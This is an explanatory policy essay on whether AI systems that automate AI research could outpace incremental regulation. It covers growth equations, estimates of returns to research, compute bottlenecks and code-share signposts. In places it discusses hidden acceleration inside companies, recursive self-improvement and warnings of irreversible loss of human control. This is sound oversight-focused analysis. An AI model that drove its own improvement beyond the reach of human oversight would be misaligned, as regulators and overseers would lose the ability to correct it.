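# Signs that AI is speeding up its own development, and when they should end learn-as-we-go regulation

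## What does learn-as-we-go regulation assume about the pace of AI?

Learn-as-we-go regulation means making modest rules now and revising them as evidence of harm or capability comes in. Governments have handled many new technologies this way, and much AI regulation follows the same pattern. Lawmakers begin with light duties, such as disclosure, and expect to tighten or drop them once they know more. This approach depends on the gradual-growth assumption, which is that AI capabilities rise slowly enough for regulators to correct the rules between one advance and the next.

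The assumption has come into question because AI companies now use their own systems to help build the next ones. If this shortens the time between generations of models, a regulator may still be gathering evidence on one generation when its successor is already in use. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets out two views in its policy statement *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). In the first, AI is a "normal technology", a phrase that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor popularized. It would spread as the printing press and the internet did, and ordinary policy tools should work. In the second, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every domain, arrives faster than anything society has adapted to before, and typical regulation may not achieve much. OpenAI is an interested party, since it uses the first view to argue for minimal new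 burdens on today's models. Still, the division is useful because it bases the choice of regulatory method partly on how fast AI is moving, which people can try to measure.

### The case for small steps

The classic argument for working this way describes how officials actually decide. Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, imagined an administrator in charge of inflation policy. The administrator could rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then compare every conceivable policy, including the abolition of markets, against the whole list, but no official has the knowledge or time to do that. The administrator could instead aim at something simple, such as keeping prices level, and leave most other values aside for the moment.

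Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020), a blog post on defence procurement, reproduces Lindblom's explanation of why a series of small changes avoids serious lasting mistakes. Policymakers know from past steps what similar steps tend to do. They don't need forecasts beyond anyone's knowledge, because no single step has to settle the problem. Each further step also tests the last prediction, and if a step turns out badly, they can often correct it fairly quickly. In a 1979 article, which Travelwest's *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)* cites for transport planners, Lindblom added that frequent small changes can move policy faster than rare large ones. His argument assumes that the next situation will resemble the last, and that policymakers will take the next step before serious damage occurs.

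Ignorance about new technologies gives regulators another reason to start small. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in 1980 in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). While a technology is still easy to control, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, and by the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". One of his examples was the motor car, whose design was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later law review article, attributes the loss of control to the groups that form around a technology and gain an interest in keeping it.

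Collingridge's answer was to favour reversible decisions. As Genus and Stirling set it out, he wanted societies to keep several options open, to prefer those with a low "control cost" (the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision), and to avoid decisions that they could not take incrementally. He owed much of this to Lindblom. But he also listed features that make a technology hard to correct, among them long lead times, capital intensity and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he thought that competition between firms or states narrowed the options further. Advanced AI has most of these features, including vast data centres and rivalry between a few companies and countries. So the tradition that best supports learn-as-we-go regulation also gives reasons to doubt that such regulation suits AI.

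### Gradual growth as three testable claims

The gradual-growth assumption is hard to prove wrong when stated loosely, but it can be tested as three separate claims: warning signs appear before serious harm, regulators have time to respond to them, and regulators can correct their mistakes.

The claim about warnings is that a test result or minor incident will point to a dangerous capability before anyone can use it to do grave damage. Investigators can check this for any such capability. A serious harm with no earlier warning would count against the claim. So would a warning that existed only in a company's internal records, since a regulator cannot act on a warning it never receives.

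Learn-as-we-go regulation assumes that public institutions will have time to respond to a warning sign before the harm occurs. Let *L* be the time between the first usable sign and the harm, and *R* the time institutions need to notice the sign, agree on a response and put it into force. The assumption holds when *L* > *R*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that understanding a new technology and developing a response already takes years, and that these human processes may not speed up along with AI. If AI progress becomes *s* times as fast and *R* stays the same, the warning time shrinks from *L* to *L*/*s*. With six years of warning and a three-year response, for example, the assumption fails once *s* reaches 2. This calculation is crude because *R* can change too. The paper adds that fast progress might spur lawmakers to act, and that AI forecasting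 tools might help institutions adapt. Fast progress might also push decision-makers into hasty and badly drafted restrictions.

Collingridge's two yardsticks for correcting mistakes are how long it takes to discover and remedy an error and how much the remedy costs. Legislators who amend a statute still cannot recall a model that people around the world have downloaded. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites warnings from leaders in the field about an "irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely such outcomes are. If a harm is irreversible, even good evidence of it comes too late for regulators to correct it.

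None of these claims requires progress to be smooth, and smooth progress does not guarantee any of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the point with a simple model in which the gap between AI capability and the capacity to control it is

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*).

The gap widens whenever *C*<sub>AI</sub> grows faster than *C*<sub>control</sub>, even without a sudden jump. The model puts two different things on one scale, so it helps explain the problem but does not measure it, and a widening gap does not by itself prove that controls are inadequate. Controls can also be inadequate when AI progress is not accelerating.

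The word "gradual" is similarly ambiguous in AI companies' own plans. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities will not leap far ahead when inputs such as computation and research effort rise only gradually. Under this assumption, developers can test their safeguards on each system before building a slightly stronger one. But the paper also treats an AI-driven acceleration of research as plausible, and warns that it could leave "very little calendar time" to react. Progress that is gradual relative to research effort can therefore still be abrupt in calendar time, which is the time legislatures work in.

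### Planning around an assumption that may fail

Planners in other fields have long had to deal with assumptions that their plans depend on but that may prove false. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army as the Cold War ended. Army planners had been extrapolating from current trends to one most likely future, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc had shown how badly that could go wrong. The method instead starts with something planners can know, which is the assumptions in their existing plan.

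Planners first list those assumptions, including unwritten ones. They then identify which ones would force a significant change to the plan if they proved false. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations, but its operations would have been the same had it fought alone. It also assumed that its long-range weapons would be effective, and the whole concept depended on that. In a later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar calls assumptions like the second one "load-bearing".

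The next question is whether an assumption is vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. Dewar and colleagues insist that planners ask what *could* happen and not narrow the answer to a best guess. For decades the Army had assumed a heavy presence in Europe. That assumption failed when the Soviet threat disappeared, which would not have looked like the most plausible way for it to fail. Dewar and colleagues also warn that technologists, among others, tend to underestimate how quickly change can come.

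For each load-bearing and vulnerable assumption, planners define signposts, which are observable events or measurements showing that the assumption is becoming false. A signpost has to be clear, and preferably hard to fake. Clarity is often harder to achieve. For example, if the Army assumes that the United States will remain the world's main peacekeeper, one intervention by the United Nations proves little, and somebody must judge how many would show that the assumption is failing. The oil company Shell found a clearer signpost when it was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform. The platform's value depended on high prices, which a political thaw with the Soviet Union might bring down, so Shell's planners named the reformers whose rise would signal a thaw, including Mikhail Gorbachev.

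An organisation can prepare through shaping actions, which are meant to control whether the assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare it for a failure it cannot prevent. An army that funds research to keep its weapons ahead of countermeasures is shaping. Shell hedged by cutting the platform's cost and declining to buy other companies' oil fields at high prices, and after prices fell it bought reserves for half of what they had cost six months earlier.

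No organisation can take every such action at once, so Dewar and colleagues add a test of timing. Planners can wait if they expect a warning early enough to complete the action. They can also wait if they expect no warning but could carry out the action quickly once the assumption has failed. Otherwise, they should consider acting now.

By this standard, learn-as-we-go regulation depends on the assumption of gradual growth. A regulator who dropped that assumption would have to reconsider what to require of developers and when, since waiting for evidence would no longer be safe.

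### Triggers and tipping points

A planner with a signpost knows what to watch, but not always at what reading to act. Later work on adaptive policy pathways, much of it by water engineers and policy analysts in the Netherlands, addresses this problem. Its central idea is the tipping point, the condition under which a policy stops meeting its objective. Planners first work out that condition, then estimate when it might arrive, which makes the plan less dependent on any one forecast. They also set triggers, the signpost values at which responses agreed in advance begin. Each trigger has to come early enough for its response to be completed by the tipping point.

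London's flood defences show how this works. The Thames Barrier closes against dangerous tides, and rising seas will make it close more often. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and the Thames Barrier*, closing it too often would prevent engineers from maintaining it properly and make it less reliable. Raising the defences upstream postpones this tipping point, because the barrier can then stay open for higher tides. Downstream, the threshold for raising defences depends on the water level at Southend-on-Sea that has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded in any year. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), a fact sheet on the scheme, sets the threshold at 5.24 metres above the national reference level.

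The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the Thames Estuary 2100 plan every ten, according to *Taking an adaptive approach*. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that the first full review brought several dates forward to leave time for planning and approval before construction. The deadline for upgrading upstream defences moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's long-term future moved from 2050 to 2040. For downstream work, the agency raised its estimate of planning time from 5 years to between 10 and 15. So even a well-run adaptive plan had badly underestimated its own *R*. There was time to correct the error because the sea rises over decades, but checking AI only every five years would miss several generations of models.

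### Signposts for AI

Leading indicators of AI progress move before the change of interest, and lagging indicators move only after it. Toner and colleagues class benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as potential leading indicators, because a system must be able to do a task before a company can hand the task over to it. Records of how companies actually use AI lag behind, but they reflect real work, which benchmarks do not. A regulator who waits for this better evidence therefore uses up part of *L*.

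Three terms describe what these indicators are meant to track. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of building AI, from coding and running experiments to choosing what to try. Chan and colleagues use the idea for anything from an AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers doing every part of the job. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems build better successors, which in turn build better ones. Full RSI needs no human work, and companies could automate a great deal of research without reaching it.

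One product of such research is algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability from the same amount of computation. Some companies track it by measuring how much computation they need to reduce a model's training error to a fixed level, since they need less as their methods improve.

### Why automated research is the likeliest point of failure

The gradual-growth assumption could also fail if a very large training run produced an unexpected leap, or if a legislature took too long over a risk that was growing slowly. But large runs need chips, buildings and electricity, which companies take years to assemble and can hardly hide, while better algorithms can come from work inside existing data centres. AI companies are also trying to automate research. Toner and colleagues note that OpenAI has announced a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

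It also threatens all three claims at once. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research speeds up enormously in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin operating outside them. Warnings would then reach the public late, and the faster pace would leave less time to respond. People would also understand less of the research as they did less of it themselves, which would make errors harder to find and fix.

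People disagree about whether events will go that way. Shortages of computation, or research tasks that AI cannot do, might hold progress to a manageable pace, and workshop participants were split between expecting rapid acceleration and expecting a plateau. Assumption-based planning treats an assumption as vulnerable once its failure is plausible, so planners can apply it without settling this dispute. The workshop also found that each camp can explain away the other's data, and that it may be difficult to detect an extreme acceleration in advance or to rule one out. For a regulator who would rather wait, this is more troubling than the disagreement itself. Under the timing test of Dewar and colleagues, the uncertainty is a reason to start early on any response that would take years to prepare.

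## How could AI research done by AI end gradual growth?

An AI company improves its models partly by employing people to find better algorithms. Once AI systems can do some of that work, every better model adds to the company's research labour, because it can take on more research tasks or do the same tasks with less computation. The added labour leads to better algorithms and so to a better model, which the company can put to work almost at once. More chips would also help, but they take years to arrive, so most of the literature asks what would happen if the stock of chips stayed the same and only the software improved.

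The extra workforce could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from an estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. Their co-authors include academics and staff of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. In one test of research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing OpenAI's daily total by that number gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. Leading AI companies employ thousands of people. The calculation assumes that OpenAI would devote all this capacity to research, and that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's systems.

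Even a workforce of that size might not keep progress accelerating, because research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. Continued acceleration depends on whether the workforce grows faster than research gets harder.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Economists describe this contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the economy as a whole. Applied to AI, it is

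*dA*/*dt* = *c* *E*<sup>*λ*</sup> *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>.

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, meaning how much a company can get from a fixed amount of computation, and *dA*/*dt* is how fast it improves. *E* is research effort, counted in human researchers or their AI equivalents, and *c* is a constant that sets the units. The exponent *λ* measures the gain from more researchers working at the same time. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. *λ* is lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as *A* rises.

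Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *g* = *c* *E*<sup>*λ*</sup> *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>. With a fixed human staff, *E* stays the same and growth slows as *A* rises. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. The growth rate becomes

*g* = *c* *k*<sup>*λ*</sup> *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>.

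If *λ* is larger than *β*, each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, growth continues at a constant rate, and if *λ* is smaller, growth fades. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/*β* is the returns to research effort.

The ratio *r* is also the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With *r* = 1.4, doubling the effort makes software 2.6 times as good, which is more than enough to double the effort again. With *r* = 0.7, software becomes only 1.6 times as good, which is not enough for another doubling, so the feedback loop weakens.

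Chan, Winter and colleagues use average values of *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01 from earlier research. With these values, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software gains in training, the growth rate rises tenfold in about 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

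These figures are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. That is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work, and other models of AI research cap *λ* at 1. With *λ* = 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months. The equation also cannot hold indefinitely, because the original figures imply infinitely many doublings within about 19 months.

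### Estimates of the returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this test to AI, assuming that AI has fully automated AI research. It compares how quickly software had improved in particular fields with how quickly research inputs had grown, and puts *r* between 1 and 4. Erdil and colleagues had earlier found a lower value for computer chess. Two later works, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), give central estimates above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these figures and adds a new one, based mainly on the fall in computation needed to run a model at a given level of performance.

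| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

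Most of the central estimates of *r* are above 1, but only the range for language models lies wholly above it, and Ho and Whitfill distrust their own data. They measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took largely from computer vision. As a check, they used the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing since late 2022. On a logarithmic scale, computing grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. If computing counts for two-thirds of research input, total input grew by 1.15 a year and *r* is about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

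Other errors could make the estimates of *r* too high or too low. AI companies were buying far more computation during the years these estimates cover, so some gains that researchers credit to software may have depended on larger machines, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training run, which would make them too low. Jones's equation was also built for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill doubt that it still works when the number of researchers grows by orders of magnitude, because some discoveries have to come in sequence and experiments take time to finish.

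### Tasks that resist automation

So far the calculation has assumed that AI does all of the research. When it does only part, the rest can hold back the whole, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the size of the effect. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *m* times as fast. The unautomated work still takes 1 − *p*, and the automated work now takes *p*/*m*. The speed-up of the whole project is therefore

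*s* = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*m*].

If 90% of the work goes ten times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, so it goes 5.3 times faster. The other tenth of the work then takes up more than half of the project's time, and even if AI did the 90% instantly, the project would go only ten times faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. If that 26% took no time, the work as a whole would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times faster.

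The formula also implies that most of the speed-up comes late. Automating half of the work can at most double the pace, while automating 99% could raise it a hundredfold. Someone who watched only the overall pace of progress might notice little change until AI was doing most of the research.

However, the share of research tasks that AI can do keeps changing, and Tadepalli models this change. The model separates that share, called capability, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computation on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks without gaining more AI researchers. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on both exceed 1.

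Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but these estimates are very uncertain. With the model's inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of a runaway. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, which suggests that tasks AI cannot yet do may slow progress less than Amdahl's law implies.

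That result depends on Tadepalli's measure of capability, which is time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. In the model, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. This assumes that only length makes a task hard. A senior researcher may need just an afternoon to decide which idea deserves a month of computation, but AI might master that decision later than many longer tasks.

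### Training, data and human review

Some delays come from work that is hard to speed up. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that the main training run of a leading model can take three months or more. If every generation needed such a run, a company could produce at most four generations a year from consecutive runs, however good its AI researchers were. Companies might get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main run, or by finding methods that reach the same level with less training. Nobody knows how far either approach can go. Slow training might not help regulators much, since each generation could be a larger step up from the last even if the interval between them stayed the same.

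Data may also run short. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In coding and mathematics, companies have partly avoided this limit by training models on the models' own attempts at problems, which a computer can check. AI research also has many quick tests that a computer can check, whereas fields such as biology depend more on slow physical experiments.

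Human review can also slow AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) predicts that review will become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as quickly as AI writes it. But a company can remove this bottleneck by checking less, and Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to move fast. A regulator therefore cannot rely on human review to slow research unless companies are obliged to keep people involved.

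### Can labour replace computation?

The most contested limit on how much AI could speed up AI research is the computing power needed for experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing AI methods uses the same scarce chips as other AI work. If a company had millions of AI researchers but a fixed number of chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results. Or they might design experiments so carefully that they need far fewer of them.

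Economists describe the two possibilities with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how much companies change their mix of computation and labour when the relative price changes. If *σ* is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more labour can make up for a lack of computation. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of computation caps research output.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies shifted strongly towards it. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which makes the two inputs easy substitutes.

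However, researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and these have become more expensive as the models have grown. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computation, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

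Both estimates rest on thin evidence, 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. The companies do not publish how much computation they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption in effect fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

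The meaning of *r* depends on which of these estimates is right. If *σ* is above 1, progress accelerates when *r* > 1, as before. If *σ* is exactly 1, only the part of *r* due to labour counts. Ho and Whitfill put that part at about a third, which brings all their estimates below 1. If *σ* is below 1, acceleration cannot continue unless ideas become easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider it implausible that ideas become easier to find, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

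Other evidence is also mixed. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computation to find and validate. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. But researchers can already predict some features of large runs from very small ones, and AI might improve these predictions. More efficient algorithms do not by themselves remove the need for large experiments, because they increase what a given amount of computation can do by the same proportion for experiments and for frontier models.

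A ceiling may also be high. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through a case in which labour and computation are mild complements, with *σ* at about 0.83. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1. Research output is then

*F* = (½*K*<sup>−0.2</sup> + ½*E*<sup>−0.2</sup>)<sup>−5</sup>,

where *K* is computation for experiments and *E* is labour. As *E* grows without limit, its term shrinks to nothing and *F* approaches 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, close to the figure of about 30 that Davidson gives. A company near that ceiling would make a year's worth of software progress in less than two weeks. A shortage of computation could therefore prevent runaway growth and still leave regulators far behind.

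### Three paths

The mildest outcome is a one-time increase in the speed of research. AI takes over coding and running experiments, research becomes several times faster, and then the remaining human tasks or the supply of chips limit the pace. In the first Amdahl case above, a year's worth of research would take about ten weeks. Regulators would struggle at first, but they could adjust once the pace settled.

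A second path is sustained faster growth, which does not require *r* to exceed 1. The loop fades at lower values only if computation stays fixed, and in practice companies keep buying chips. Suppose the computation for running AI researchers grows at a steady rate *g*<sub>*K*</sub>. Research effort then grows at *g*<sub>*A*</sub> + *g*<sub>*K*</sub>, because better software and more chips both add AI researchers. Under Jones's equation, steady progress equals *r* times the growth of effort, so *g*<sub>*A*</sub> = *r*(*g*<sub>*A*</sub> + *g*<sub>*K*</sub>), which gives

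*g*<sub>*A*</sub> = *r* *g*<sub>*K*</sub> / (1 − *r*).

An all-human workforce growing at the same rate *g*<sub>*K*</sub> would produce progress at a rate of only *r* *g*<sub>*K*</sub>. The loop multiplies steady growth by 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 5 when *r* is 0.8. An estimate of *r* below 1 rules out runaway growth with a fixed supply of chips, but regulators could still face permanently faster progress.

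People might remain central on this path. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, people choose the research directions and judge the results, while AI does most of the work in between.

The third path is runaway growth, in which *r* stays above 1 even after the brakes have taken effect. Toner and colleagues describe a version that begins with a productivity gain of perhaps 20%, then multiplies research output by 10, then 100, then 1,000, while human involvement drops towards zero. This growth would eventually end too, because software cannot improve past the limits of computation and physics, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

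A rough calculation suggests that AI companies have not yet reached the threshold for runaway growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. They find that acceleration can sustain itself without more staff or chips only if each one-point gain on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Using the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, with signs that it is rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call this calibration "very loose". They also find the evidence for each proposed bottleneck less than overwhelming, and conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

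### Telling the paths apart

Early on, the three paths look much the same. A lab whose research goes 1.35 times faster could be near the top of a small step or at the start of a runaway. Better data may not settle which, since each camp at the workshop held by Toner and colleagues could explain away the other's evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could treat this as proof of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that companies would soon fix. Similarly, a growing list of automated tasks might show that the loop is gaining strength, or only that companies had automated the tasks easiest to specify and check.

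A step up would look more likely if AI's share of the work rose but algorithmic progress did not speed up, and staff spent more and more of their time on the same few tasks or waiting for chips. Sustained faster growth would look more likely if researchers kept moving into new kinds of work, and progress settled at a higher rate that followed purchases of computation.

It would be evidence of a runaway if each doubling of software efficiency took less time than the last while staff and computation grew no faster than before. An earlier hint would be AI moving up what Toner and colleagues call a ladder of research tasks, from engineering to running experiments, proposing ideas and finally setting strategy. They caution that evidence about the top of the ladder may appear only shortly before full automation. Companies' use of chips might provide evidence sooner, for instance if they gave a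 growing share of computation to experiments designed by AI.

Researchers could also test directly what might slow AI progress. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group discovers, which would show how tightly computing power limits new ideas. They also suggest testing whether methods that succeed in small training runs still work in large ones. In Tadepalli's model, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about a runaway, more than all the other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to share that rate and how they divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems.

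Faster AI research inside a company might not immediately change much outside it. AI could become excellent at improving AI but still need costly data, or slow trial and error, before it could do much in manufacturing or medicine. Toner and colleagues point out that such a lag could give governments time to act, but the workshop's participants disagreed about whether to expect one.

A regulator who waited to be certain that doublings were getting shorter would lose time to act. According to figures from Chan, Winter and colleagues, the first three doublings after full automation would take about 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. By the time the third confirmed the trend, ten and a half months would have passed and AI progress would be more than twice as fast as at the start.

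## What do AI's share of code and the number of experiments show?

AI companies publish some figures about their own work long before anyone could confirm that progress is accelerating. The best known is the share of code that AI writes, which has risen very quickly. But companies count different kinds of code, so their percentages are hard to compare.

### What the companies count

In May 2026, Anthropic attributed to its model, Claude, more than 80% of the code it merged, or accepted into its shared codebase. This figure covers lines that went into production. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated the share at 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's system for tracing authorship has gaps, and other software, not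 people, wrote some of the remaining lines.

*Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports a statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generates 75% of all new code at the company and that engineers approve it. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. But this broader measure includes code for products such as search and maps, so it is weak evidence about AI research in particular.

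*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that AI writes at least 75% of the company's new code. OpenAI's own research reports track the volume of code instead of AI's share. A chart in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) plots the lines of code changed per contributor. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reads the chart as showing roughly an eightfold rise.

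Anthropic also reports an eightfold increase in the amount of code its typical engineer merged per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer.

### Why code share is a weak signpost

A percentage cannot rise above 100, and this one is already close. Suppose engineers keep writing a fixed amount of code *H* by hand, while AI writes a share *s* of the total. The total is then

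*V* = *H* / (1 − *s*).

When *s* is 50%, the company produces twice as much code as its engineers would alone. At 80% it produces five times as much, at 90% ten times, and at 99% a hundred times. Going from ten times to a hundred raises the share by only nine percentage points, so a regulator watching the share would see little change just as AI's output was growing most.

The volume of code has no such ceiling, but it is a poor guide to value. Anthropic calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and METR (2026) finds it hard to translate code production into research productivity. Some of the new code does work that nobody would have done by hand. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four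 years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of labour, because nobody would have made them without Claude.

Code volume has also surged well outside the AI companies. Anthropic notes that GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their code, recorded about a billion changes in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Much of what looks like faster AI research may therefore be a change in how everyone writes software. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes staff complaining that the company's AI codes badly and makes their jobs harder. Engineers can approve a lot of code without gaining much from it, though memes are weak evidence about productivity.

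Estimating the labour behind each change can bring us closer to measuring its value. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did this for about 7,500 pull requests, or proposed changes, to the public code of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Three AI models read each request's description and a sample of the changed code, then estimated how long the work would take a person, and Epoch used the middle estimate. This stops a long but trivial change from counting as a large one, though it doesn't measure whether the work was worth doing.

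Code share also doesn't measure who chose the work. A line in a routine test counts as much as a line in a new training method, whether a person or an AI decided to write it. At Anthropic, AI was leading only 26% of research and development work in August 2026, three months after its share of merged code had passed 80%. Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

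Dewar and colleagues wanted signposts to be clear and hard to fake, and AI's share of code falls short on both. A company can raise its figure by including scripts or lower it by leaving out code with uncertain authorship. Bodkin and colleagues found that some coding tools leave no trace by default, and that a common way of tidying up a project's history erases the traces that others leave. If regulators attached duties to a percentage, companies would have a reason to choose a definition that kept their figure below it.

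Coding is a large part of AI research, so if AI wrote only 5% of code, that would have been good evidence that full automation was some way off. The share is now too high to offer that reassurance. At Anthropic, it rose from a few per cent to over 80% in about 15 months. The speed matters too, because a legislature could easily take longer than that to write a law.

### More experiments, or just more chips?

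Experiments are closer to research than code is, because researchers run them to find out whether an idea works. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025.

The rise in experiments coincided with heavier use of Codex, but OpenAI cautions that its available computation had also grown significantly since 2025. Researchers with more chips would probably run more experiments even without help from AI, and the published figures do not separate the two causes. Reporting experiments per unit of computation would help, although a company could raise that number by running smaller experiments.

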